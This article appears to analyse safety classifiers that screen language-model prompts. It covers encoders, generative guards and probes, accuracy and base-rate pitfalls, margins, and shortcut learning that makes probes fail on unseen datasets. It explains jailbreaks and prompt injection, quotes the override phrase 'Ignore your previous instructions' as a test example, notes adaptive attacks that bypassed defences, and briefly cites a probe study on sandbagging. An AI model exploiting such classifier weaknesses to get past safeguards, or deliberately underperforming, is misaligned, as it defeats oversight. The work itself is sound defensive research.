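# Classification accuracy and representational robustness in safety classifiers for language-model inputs

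## Input classifiers, their accuracy scores and their internal representations

An input classifier is a model that labels a prompt as malicious or benign before a main language model acts on it. Developers place input classifiers in front of chat assistants and in front of agents, programs in which a language model reads e-mails, web pages or other software's output and takes actions for a user. One kind of malicious prompt is the jailbreak, in which the user writes instructions meant to override the model's safety training. Another is the prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read as data, such as an e-mail, hoping the model will follow them. A third is the harmful request, which asks for something the model should not supply, with or without a trick. When the classifier flags a prompt, the application can block it or send it to a weaker model.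 Anthropic uses a weaker model for some requests made to Claude Fable 5, according to IBM's *Anthropic launches most powerful AI model yet, with new safety guardrails*.

Published scores for these classifiers are often very high. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists an accuracy of 99.93% for the security company's prompt-injection detector, and Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, reproduced the near-perfect results that earlier work had reported for classifiers of a different design. By itself, a score of 99% implies little about prompts unlike those in the test set. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, describe a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, a common summary of accuracy, on held-out data. The same detector flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related topics. Shire and Kim drew these prompts from public sources and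 chose them to provoke false alarms, so the figure does not estimate the error rate in ordinary traffic.

### Three designs and one prompt

Most input classifiers are text encoders, generative guard models, or probes on the main model itself. An example prompt from Meta's developer documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is convenient for comparing these three designs. It begins "Ignore your previous instructions" and then asks for directions for some unsafe action.

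A text encoder is a network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and does not generate text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is an encoder that Meta fine-tuned, or trained further, on labelled prompts. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder's layers give each token a vector and repeatedly update it based on the other tokens. A small final layer then takes one vector that represents the whole prompt and computes two numbers, one for "benign" and one for "malicious", which a standard function converts into probabilities. In Meta's documentation, the malicious probability is 1.000 for the example prompt and 0.001 for the greeting "Hello, world!" The application compares this score with a threshold and acts on the result.

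Encoders are small and fast. Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* reports 92.4 milliseconds per classification on a data-centre chip for the 86-million-parameter version and 19.3 milliseconds for the 22-million-parameter version. Both versions read at most 512 tokens at once, so a developer has to split a longer document and scan the pieces. Protect AI's detector has the same general design. It covers only English prompt injections and, according to its model card, does not detect jailbreaks.

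A generative guard is a language model that generates its verdict as text, one token at a time. One example is Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. Software inserts the user's prompt into a template, which Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* reproduces. The template contains a statement of the task, a list of 14 hazard categories ranging from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters, the conversation, and an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and list any violated categories on the second. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* shows the output for a question about making a bomb, which is "unsafe" followed by "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons. Developers can adapt the guard to their own policy by rewriting the category descriptions, whereas they would have to retrain an encoder.

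Developers still have to convert the generated text into a label. *DARWIN* (2026), which compares several guards, lists a separate rule for each. For Llama Guard 3, the software looks for the word "safe" or "unsafe", while for Google's ShieldGemma it compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next token. The choice of rule affects testing because a developer needs a score to have an adjustable threshold. In the software wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents under the title *Llama Guard*, the guard returns only a label, so the developer must read the token probabilities to get a score.

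The remaining design, a probe, needs no separate safety model. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes as it processes text. The language model's own weights stay fixed. Fomin fed each prompt to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in its normal chat format. He then took the last layer's vector at the last token of the user's message, just before the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector, using learned weights, and converts it into a probability. In the example prompt, the last token is part of the request for the unsafe action, but its vector can also contain information about the opening words because each layer can add information from earlier tokens.

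*PGuard* (2026), which proposes a guard of this general type, calls such designs "native" because they take their signal from the model they protect. It calls encoders and generative guards "external", and compares four native guards with eight external ones. A probe adds almost no computation because the main model computes the vector anyway. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which customers who rent the model over the internet normally lack.

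The designs also differ in what they count as malicious. Under Meta's definition, Prompt Guard 2 should flag any explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt asks for anything harmful. Taken alone, the sentence "Ignore your previous instructions" from the example prompt is therefore malicious for Prompt Guard 2, but it matches none of Llama Guard's hazard categories. The question about bomb-making, taken alone, is unsafe for Llama Guard and benign for Prompt Guard 2. Both classifiers would be correct under their own definitions. Fomin's malicious class is broader than either and includes harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract hidden system information. Two accuracy figures for "malicious prompt detection" may therefore refer to different tasks.

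In August 2026, Meta's developer documentation still listed Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 as its current models. Both date from 2025. Prompt Guard 2 was released as part of LlamaFirewall, a set of protective tools (The Hacker News, 2025) that Meta also runs in production, according to Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues. Older versions remain in circulation. The page for the original model, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, showed about 4.5 million downloads in September 2026. Other organisations have released guards trained on far more data. *TRACE* (2026) lists 13,997 training examples for the first Llama Guard of 2023 and 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard of 2025.

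### What the scores measure

A test of an input classifier produces four counts. True positives (TP) are malicious prompts that the classifier flags, and false negatives (FN) are malicious prompts that it lets through. False positives (FP) are benign prompts that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are benign prompts that it lets through. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all prompts that receive the right label, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).
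- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of malicious prompts that the classifier flags, TP / (TP + FN).
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags, FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are malicious, TP / (TP + FP).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one class, so they do not change with the mix of malicious and benign prompts. Precision and F1 do, which matters because benchmarks often contain about as many attacks as benign prompts, while real traffic may contain very few attacks. For example, suppose a classifier with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate receives 100,000 prompts in each of two settings.

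| | Balanced benchmark | One attack per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious / benign prompts | 50,000 / 50,000 | 100 / 99,900 |
| Attacks caught | 49,500 | 99 |
| False alarms | 500 | 999 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Precision | 99% | 9% |
| F1 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The classifier is identical in both columns, but in the second, about ten of every eleven flags fall on harmless prompts. If π is the share of malicious prompts in the traffic, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then precision equals πr / (πr + (1 − π)f). When attacks are rare, the term (1 − π)f dominates the denominator, and further gains in recall hardly improve precision. For even half of the flags in this example to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate on the same traffic but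 miss every attack.

All of these ratios depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so the developer has to balance the two. The chosen threshold can also vary widely between training runs. Shire and Kim trained the same encoder five times with different random starting conditions, each time choosing the threshold with the best F1 on validation data, and the thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

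AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, does not require choosing a threshold because it summarises performance across all of them. It equals the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one, so a perfect ordering gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. However, it gives equal weight to false-positive rates that no operator would accept. Recall at 1% false positives is more practical. It is the recall when the threshold is set so that one benign prompt in a hundred gets flagged.

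Meta's figures for the two generations of Prompt Guard show how widely AUC and recall at a low false-positive rate can diverge. On the company's English test, the first version had an AUC of 0.987 but a recall of only 21.2% at 1% false positives. It missed nearly four in five attacks at a setting that would already produce too many false alarms for many applications. The AUC can still be high because false-positive rates between 0 and 1% make up only a hundredth of the curve's width. A classifier with 21.2% recall at the 1% mark could in principle reach an AUC of about 0.992. Version 2 raised the AUC by just 0.011, to 0.998, but raised recall at 1% false positives to 97.5%. Meta attributes the improvement to a change in the training objective that penalises overconfident scores on benign prompts.

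Scores near 99% come mostly from detectors of jailbreaks and injections. Scores for detecting harmful requests can be lower. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports average F1 scores of 90.9 and 92.1 (out of 100) over seven benchmarks for its developers' own two input guards, the highest averages among the open models in its comparison. For Llama Guard 4, Meta reports a recall of 69%, a false-positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% on English text, but these figures are for screening model responses on an in-house test set. These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the guards, because the test sets, policies and mix of classes all differ. Meta cites the mismatch of policies as its reason for not publishing a comparison with competitors.

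Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks a particular jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". This figure is the classifier's recall on one known technique. Anthropic had earlier stated that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback to a weaker model. The false-positive rate cannot be calculated from this figure, because the remaining sessions mix justified and mistaken flags in unknown proportions.

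### Tests on familiar sources, on new sources and against an adversary

The meaning of a score depends just as much on where the test prompts came from. In an in-distribution test, they come from the same sources as the training data. Researchers usually hold out part of each dataset for testing, or use cross-validation, which repeats the training and testing with a different part held out each time. The classifier is therefore tested on new prompts that share the formatting, topics and typical phrasing of its training prompts.

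In a test on new sources, every test prompt comes from a collection that was not used in training. Classifiers usually do worse on these tests. Fomin's probe on Llama 3.1 had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation, but 0.912 when he kept the whole source of the test prompts out of training. Across pairs of one benign and one malicious prompt, the share in which the benign prompt scored higher rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin points out that leaving out one type of attack is a weaker check if the remaining training data come from the same datasets as the test prompts.

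Protect AI tested its detector on an evaluation set and on 20,000 prompts from datasets outside the training data. Accuracy fell from 99.93% on the first to 95.25% on the second, almost entirely because the detector wrongly flagged more benign prompts. Recall barely changed, from 99.94% to 99.74%, but precision dropped from 99.92% to 91.59%. Together, these figures imply that the false-positive rate rose more than a hundredfold, from roughly 0.08% to roughly 9.3%. The fall of under five points in accuracy obscures the size of that increase. At the higher rate, if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 9,300 false alarms for every 100 attacks it caught. The rate on real traffic could be lower or higher, since that traffic may not resemble those 20,000 prompts.

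The third kind of test uses an adaptive attacker, who sees the classifier's decisions and revises the prompt in response. Shire and Kim explicitly exclude this case. In their static setting, the attacker draws prompts from a fixed distribution and gets no feedback. A list of disguised attacks prepared in advance is still static in this sense. Adaptive tests are much harder to pass. Fomin cites work from 2025 in which Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve recent defences.

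He treats the adaptive test and the test on new sources as complementary, which seems right. A classifier that does well on new sources may still fail against a determined adversary, and failure on new sources is a problem even without an attack, since ordinary users bring unfamiliar topics and formats every day.

### Representations, and three meanings of robustness

The way a classifier represents a prompt partly explains why it might do well on familiar sources and badly on new ones. The representation, also called an embedding or hidden state, is the vector of numbers that the network computes and that is used to assign the label. In an encoder, this vector is the input to the final layer. In a generative guard, it is the hidden state from which the model predicts the first word of its verdict. In a probe, it is the hidden state that the researcher extracts from the main model.

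In the last step, the classifier usually computes a weighted sum w·h + b, where h is the vector representing the prompt, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant, and compares the result with a threshold to choose a label. This places a flat boundary in the space of vectors, with "malicious" on one side and "benign" on the other. The distance from a prompt's vector to the boundary is its margin. Accuracy measures only whether each test prompt falls on the correct side, so it does not show how the network arranged the vectors or what they encode.

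Mashaido and Das (2026) write in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks* that "high detection performance does not imply representational robustness". The literature has no agreed definition of representational robustness. A broad one would be the degree to which a representation keeps supporting the right label when the wording, the source or the model version changes but the intent of the prompt does not. Researchers who study it measure at least three different things.

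One is stability, which means that the vector should hardly move when someone fixes a typo or swaps a word for a synonym. The natural measure is the distance between the representations before and after the edit. Another is separation, which means that malicious and benign prompts occupy different regions. Mashaido and Das mainly mean separation. They compute the average distance between classes and the smallest distance between any clean prompt and any obfuscated one, which they too call a margin, although it involves no decision boundary. They also measure the spread of vectors within a class and interpret a large spread as instability, but this compares different prompts, so it doesn't test how editing a prompt changes its vector.

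The remaining meaning is transfer, which requires that features that predict the label in the training data also predict it in new data. A feature is a shortcut if it fails this requirement because it tracks the label for reasons unrelated to what makes a prompt malicious. Fomin studies transfer by asking whether the weights that a probe assigns to features persist when individual datasets are removed.

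These properties can come apart, and a toy case with two-number representations is enough to show it. Suppose the classifier reads only the first number and flags a prompt when that number is positive. A typo that moves a prompt from (2, 0) to (2, 10) has shifted the vector a long way, yet the score and the margin are exactly what they were. A typo that moves another prompt from (0.1, 0) to (−0.1, 0) has shifted it by very little and reversed the label. What counts for the decision is the part of the movement that lies along w, and the raw distance does not reveal how large that part is. (If the developer later retrained the final layer so that it also used the second number, the first movement could start to matter.)

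Stability does not guarantee separation either. A network that mapped every prompt to the same vector would be perfectly stable and entirely useless.

The most troublesome case for an evaluator is a representation that is stable and well separated but does not transfer. Suppose that all the benign prompts in the training data are e-mails and all the malicious ones are role-play scenarios, and that the network has learned to encode only whether a text is laid out like an e-mail. Typos and synonyms do not move the vectors, and a wide gap separates the classes. The classifier scores 100% on held-out prompts from the same two sources, as it would if it had learned to recognise malicious intent. But the representation of an e-mail containing an injected instruction falls deep inside the benign region.

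## Why equal accuracy can rest on robust or fragile representations

The e-mail example is extreme, but the same reasoning applies to any classifier whose last step is linear. With the threshold set to zero, the label depends only on the sign of a single number, w·h + b, while the representation h usually contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. A perfect score on 10,000 test prompts therefore establishes the sign of w·h + b for each prompt but leaves almost everything else about the representations undetermined.

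Moving a representation at right angles to w never changes its score. Such movement could encode which dataset a prompt came from, or how many typos it contains, without affecting accuracy, AUC or any other measure computed from the scores. The representation of an untested prompt can also fall on either side of the boundary without changing the test results.

Two networks can even produce the same output for every possible input and still have different hidden representations. For example, a network might multiply its input x by a matrix W₁ and then by a matrix W₂. If M is any invertible matrix, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for every x, but the hidden vector changes from W₁x to MW₁x. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses linear networks of this kind and concludes that function and hidden representation can vary separately. In the experiments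 of *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), networks with very similar representations nearly always performed alike, but networks with dissimilar representations often did too.

### The margin and the size of a safe change

The margin of a prompt is |w·h + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Dividing by ‖w‖ matters because doubling w and b doubles every score without moving the boundary. However, *Geometry-Lite* (2026), which builds a safety probe from the margins at each layer of a language model, uses the undivided score as the margin in its linear version.

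A margin guarantees robustness only when combined with a limit on how far a change to the input can move the representation h. Let L be a number such that changing the input by an amount e moves h by at most L·e. The smallest such number is called the Lipschitz constant. The score then changes by at most ‖w‖·L·e, and it changes that much only if h moves straight towards or away from the boundary. Flipping the label requires a score change of at least |w·h + b|, so the input must change by at least |w·h + b| / (‖w‖·L), which is the margin divided by L.

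*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of classifiers with such guarantees, interprets the bound as a minimum distance from the input to the decision boundary, though the true distance may be much larger. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives the corresponding result for image classifiers with several classes, where the margin is the gap between the two highest scores and the label cannot flip if the gap exceeds √2·L·e. The same paper warns that it is circular to measure how far an edit moved the scores and then check that prompts with a larger margin kept their labels, because the algebra guarantees that they did.

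The bound also shows why raw margins are not comparable between networks. Multiplying every representation by ten and dividing w by ten would leave all scores the same but make every margin ten times as large. L would also be ten times as large, so margin / L would not change.

L is hard to find for text. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the usual constant assumes inputs made of real numbers and does not directly apply to text. One substitute for e is the Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. An image can change by an arbitrarily small amount, but the smallest edit to a prompt has a distance of 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about edited prompts unless margin / L exceeds 1.

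L must also cover edits that should change the label. Changing one letter turns "Do not ignore your earlier instructions" into "Do now ignore your earlier instructions", and a good classifier should label the two sentences differently. If it does, their representations lie on opposite sides of the boundary, so L must be at least the sum of the two margins, and at least one of the sentences has a margin / L of one half or less. Since the same L applies to every prompt, this pair weakens the guarantee for all the others. Testing many edits does not give a usable L either, because the largest movement in a sample may be smaller than the true maximum, and an L that is too small overstates the safe distance.

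Researchers have obtained guarantees for some text classifiers, but only over short distances. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) computed L for convolutional classifiers, which have a simpler structure than current guards, and trained the classifiers to keep L at 1. On a dataset of news articles, they could verify that 38.80% of texts were classified correctly and would keep their label after any single character edit. For two edits, the figure was 13.93%. *CERT-ED* (2024) instead uses smoothing, which does not require L and combines the classifier's decisions on many randomly altered copies of a text. The guarantee applies only to this combined classifier, so a developer would have to deploy that version.

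### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Even if L were known, the margin would not reliably show which classifier has learned the right feature. Suppose each prompt's representation consists of two numbers. The intent feature m is +1 for a malicious prompt and −1 for a benign one. The surface feature s is +3 if the prompt is worded like an attack and −3 if it is not. In the benchmark, m and s always have the same sign. Classifier A uses m as its score, and classifier B uses 0.2m + s.

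| Prompt | m | s | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, worded like an attack | +1 | +3 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Benign, worded plainly | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3.2 |
| Benign, worded like an attack | −1 | +3 | −1 | 2.8 |
| Malicious, worded plainly | +1 | −3 | 1 | −2.8 |

Only the top two rows occur in the benchmark, and both classifiers label them correctly. A's margin is 1, while B's is 3.2 / √1.04, or about 3.14. B is also more confident on these prompts, and its log loss, the penalty that training usually minimises, is 0.04 compared with 0.31 for A. An evaluator with only the benchmark would have good reason to prefer B.

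In the bottom two rows, A is right on both prompts and B is wrong on both. B gives the benign prompt worded like an attack a score of 2.8, which the logistic function converts into a 94% probability that the prompt is malicious. In the rows above, the two classifiers are equally accurate, and B has the larger margin even though it is the fragile one.

This is consistent with the bound. A and B use the same representation and therefore have the same L, so B's safe distance is about three times A's. But the bound covers movements in every direction up to a certain length, while real edits move the representation in particular directions. Rewording a plain benign prompt in the vocabulary of attacks moves it from (−1, −3) to (−1, 3), a distance of 6, which is beyond either classifier's guarantee. This movement is parallel to A's boundary and leaves A's score unchanged, but about 5.9 of the 6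 units are towards B's boundary.

B is more robust than A to some kinds of change. If typos shifted both numbers at random by one or two units, B's margin would prevent mistakes that A would make. Which classifier is more robust depends on the changes that occur in use, and a benchmark with only the top two rows provides no information about them.

### Why training tends towards the surface feature

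*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates the general problem of shortcuts with a toy example in which a network learns to distinguish pictures of stars and moons. The training stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all predict the label, so no test on similar pictures can reveal which one the network uses. A simple network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

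D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two cases, and which one applies affects the choice of remedy. In the first, a shortcut improves accuracy on the training sources, as when a skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Removing the shortcut then lowers benchmark accuracy. In the second, which they call underspecification, many classifiers do equally well on the benchmark and the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. A and B are a case of underspecification, because replacing B with A does not reduce accuracy.

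Their examples show that models with similar scores on familiar data can perform differently on new data. In one, they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, each using different variants to represent groups of closely correlated ones. The predictors did about equally well on British participants, and their small differences there were only weakly related to performance on non-British participants (rank correlation 0.135). In a theoretical model of networks with random first-layer weights, two networks had indistinguishable error on familiar data, but a small shift in the inputs could triple the error of one and hardly affect the other.

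Underspecification explains why training might return B, but not why it would return B rather than A, which depends on the details of the learning procedure. Suppose a developer trains a logistic regression on the two-feature benchmark by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Each weight's adjustment is proportional to the size of its feature. If the weights start at zero and the data are balanced, the weight on s grows exactly three times as fast as the weight on m, so after any number of steps the score is k(m + 3s) for some positive k. The benign prompt worded like an attack gets a score of 8k, so it is misclassified however long training lasts. The resulting classifier has the largest margin that any linear classifier can achieve on these data, √10 or about 3.16.

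Rescaling both features to ±1 removes the preference for the surface feature but doesn't create one for intent. Training then produces k(m + s), which is zero for any prompt whose features disagree. Rescaling fails altogether if the surface cue is spread over many coordinates. With nine copies of a ±1 surface feature and one intent feature, training again gives the misleading prompt a score of 8k.

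Adding the right examples helps more. If the developer includes just one benign prompt worded like an attack, A becomes the classifier with the largest margin, but training may take a very long time to reach it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) shows that, in data of this type, the weight on the misleading feature relative to the valid one can shrink as slowly as 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, the relative weight at step 1,000 would not halve until step 1,000,000.

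Real representations also have many more than two dimensions, which gives the classifier another way to fit the examples that a shortcut gets wrong. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature always matched the label. A second was ten times as large but matched it only 90% of the time, and the other 298 were random noise. The classifier reached 100% training accuracy by using the larger feature for most examples and fitting the exceptions through coincidences in the noise. On new data in which the larger feature was wrong 90% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%. They also prove that the largest-margin classifier behaves this way when exceptions are rare, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise features.

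This theory is directly relevant to probes because a probe is a linear classifier on fixed features. *Probing the Probes* (2025) cites the result that logistic regression without a constant term converges to the largest-margin direction when the data are perfectly separable. A penalty on large weights changes the exact solution, but Puli and colleagues found that the dependence on the shortcut persisted with such a penalty. Retraining might not expose this dependence. Fomin notes that his logistic regression is deterministic for fixed settings, so every run on the same data would give the same weights, including any on shortcuts.

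Networks that learn their own features tend to use the simplest feature that predicts the label, which is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an extreme case in which one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all the complex features left the AUC at 1.0, whereas scrambling the simple one reduced it to 0.5. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises later research that separates how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. When intent and wording predict the label equally well, the network uses whichever is easier to extract.

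*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this can happen in a small network. The correct label depends on whether two binary features differ, so neither is informative alone. The word "shoot" is a rough parallel, since it is harmless before "a wedding" and alarming before "a guest". A third feature, the shortcut, is misleading but agrees with the label in nearly all examples. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Most examples then have large margins and contribute little to further training, which suppresses learning of the correct rule. As the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to zero where it doesn't, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the correct rule without the shortcut.

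The proof covers only two-layer networks and requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that, with a constant share, the network eventually learns the correct rule but also keeps the shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by treating learning as data compression. In this theory, more data moves a learner from a simple shortcut to a complex feature only if the improvement in prediction justifies the added complexity. The shortcut in the two-feature benchmark makes no errors, so even a million more prompts from the same sources would not justify any added complexity.

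Published explanations for defences against prompt attacks are less formal. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) studies language models fine-tuned to resist attacks and attributes their shortcuts to the training data. Attack collections contain highly regular phrasing, and their labels don't indicate why a prompt is malicious. The collections also lack harmless prompts that resemble attacks, so training never penalises a model for rejecting such prompts. This gap corresponds to the missing third row in the table above.

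Even if a large language model encodes the intent behind an input, a probe may not learn to extract it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, offer evidence from a different task, the detection of deceptive answers by Llama 3.1. A probe they trained on role-play scenarios had an AUC of only 0.606 on a dataset of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A probe they trained on the sandbagging data, using just 100 directions derived from the role-play data, reached 0.869. The hidden states therefore contained the necessary information, but the first probe had given more weight to other directions. With as few as 8 to 15 well-chosen directions, probes trained on role-play came close to those trained on the test data. However, Yoo and Skapars used labelled test examples to choose the directions, so this result is an upper limit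 on transfer, and they studied only one model and one training dataset.

### When a representation should move

So far, robustness has meant that irrelevant changes don't change the label. A representation can also fail in the opposite way, by hardly responding when the intent changes. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced this problem for image classifiers as excessive invariance. Classifier B has both faults. If a user rewords a plain benign prompt to resemble an attack, B's score rises from −3.2 to 2.8 and the label wrongly changes. If a user instead makes a malicious prompt's purpose harmless but keeps the wording, the score falls only from 3.2 to 2.8 and the label wrongly stays the same. Both edits produce the prompt (−1, 3).

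The large margin that protects B's label against small movements also makes the second error certain. The malicious prompt at (1, 3) lies 3.14 from B's boundary, and removing the malicious intent moves it by only 2, so B's label stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, demonstrated such errors in image classifiers. They made small changes to images that altered the class human labellers assigned, although the classifier's label provably could not change. They also found that defences against irrelevant changes made classifiers worse at recognising relevant ones.

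A larger safe distance is therefore not always better. An edit that preserves intent should move h towards the boundary by less than the margin, but an edit that reverses intent should move h across the boundary, even if it changes only one word. Neither L nor the margin distinguishes these cases, because neither depends on how an edit changes the meaning.

For text, *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls the two failures fickleness and obstinacy. A fickle classifier changes its label when a word is replaced with a synonym, and an obstinate one keeps its label when an antonym reverses the meaning. Antonyms do not always change the correct answer, so someone has to confirm the label for each edited text. For example, if the task is to judge whether "we should go out and have fun" implies outdoor activities, the answer stays the same when the weather earlier in the sentence changes from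 great to bad. To test probes, *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a more targeted edit that replaces the harmful content of a request with something innocuous while keeping its grammar.

Developers can build the same contrast into training. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an earlier version of HaloGuard 2.0, pairs harmful prompts with benign ones that stay on the same topic and keep the alarming vocabulary where possible. It claims that intent is then the only way the guard can tell them apart, which is too strong because two prompts with different intents must differ somewhere in their wording. The benign versions each take one of nine fixed angles, such as history, statistics or law enforcement, and a guard could learn to recognise the typical phrasing of those angles.

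## Surface wording learned in place of harmful intent

Classifier B in the two-feature example depends on a prompt's wording and hardly at all on its intent. Wang and colleagues tested whether probes on real language models do the same. They took malicious prompts from public datasets such as HarmBench and AdvBench, and ordinary prompts from datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. They ran the prompts through seven open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, and recorded the last layer's vector at the last token. They then used these vectors to train a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the largest margin between classes.

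### Probes on unseen collections

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one benign and one malicious collection of prompts. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two collections was consistently above 98%. They then tested probes trained on Alpaca (benign) and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions (both malicious) on three unseen collections. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

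| Malicious training data | Same sources | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

HarmBench and AdvBench supply only malicious prompts here, so accuracy on them equals recall. Probes that made almost no mistakes on familiar sources missed between 69.5% and 100% of HarmBench prompts. Larger models did not help. With BeaverTailsEval as training data, recall on HarmBench was 29.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 13.0% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

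An accuracy of zero looks worse than guessing and might mean that the probe learned a feature that predicts the wrong label. That feature could plausibly be whether a prompt is a question or a command. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mainly of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of commands such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe could separate them by classifying questions as malicious and commands as benign. Most prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench are commands, so such a probe would classify nearly all of them as benign.

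Wang and colleagues also found that probes on the first layer of three models already scored 94.2% to 97.9% on familiar sources, which fits this explanation. At that depth, there has been little opportunity for information from the rest of the prompt to reach the last token's vector, so a cue as simple as the final punctuation mark may have been nearly enough.

However, this is an interpretation, and the Dolly results count against its simplest version, because the probes labelled 79% to 95% of Dolly prompts benign even though many of them are questions. Near-zero recall could also occur without a reversed feature. A probe that responded only to the style of its malicious training prompts would label everything unfamiliar as benign, and would also score close to 0% on HarmBench and close to 100% on Dolly. The AUC for HarmBench prompts against Dolly prompts would help to separate the two explanations.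 It should be well below 0.5 if the probe's main feature is reversed, and near or above 0.5 if the probe responds only to the style of its training prompts.

In both cases, part of the problem may be that each probe was trained on a single malicious dataset. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on many datasets and kept the test dataset out of training. Their probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of about 0.81 on HarmBench, and about 0.91 when they appended a short instruction to classify the message. These figures can't be compared with a recall of 29%, but they show that a probe can rank unseen HarmBench prompts well above chance when its training data are more varied. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

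### What a matching word-count score implies

Wang and colleagues compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which use no language model. A naive Bayes classifier counts how often each n-gram (a sequence of n adjacent words) occurs in the malicious and benign training prompts, then classifies a new prompt by combining these frequencies as though the n-grams occurred independently. Classifiers using single words and word pairs had accuracies from 0.84 to 1.00 on familiar sources, exceeding 0.95 for most combinations of datasets. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes may also rely on surface patterns.

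If one classifier is right on 99% of prompts and another on 95%, they must agree on at least 94%, whatever features they use. A person who judged only the intent of each prompt would agree with the word counts just as often. A high n-gram score therefore shows only that the benchmark cannot distinguish a classifier that detects intent from one that counts words, so the probe's 99% accuracy is not evidence that it does either.

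Wang and colleagues report naive Bayes scores only for familiar sources, although comparing the two methods on unfamiliar prompts would be more informative. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, cites them as finding that both methods fail on new distributions, which goes beyond their published figures. He also provides a better comparison, using prompts whose vocabulary does not reveal the label.

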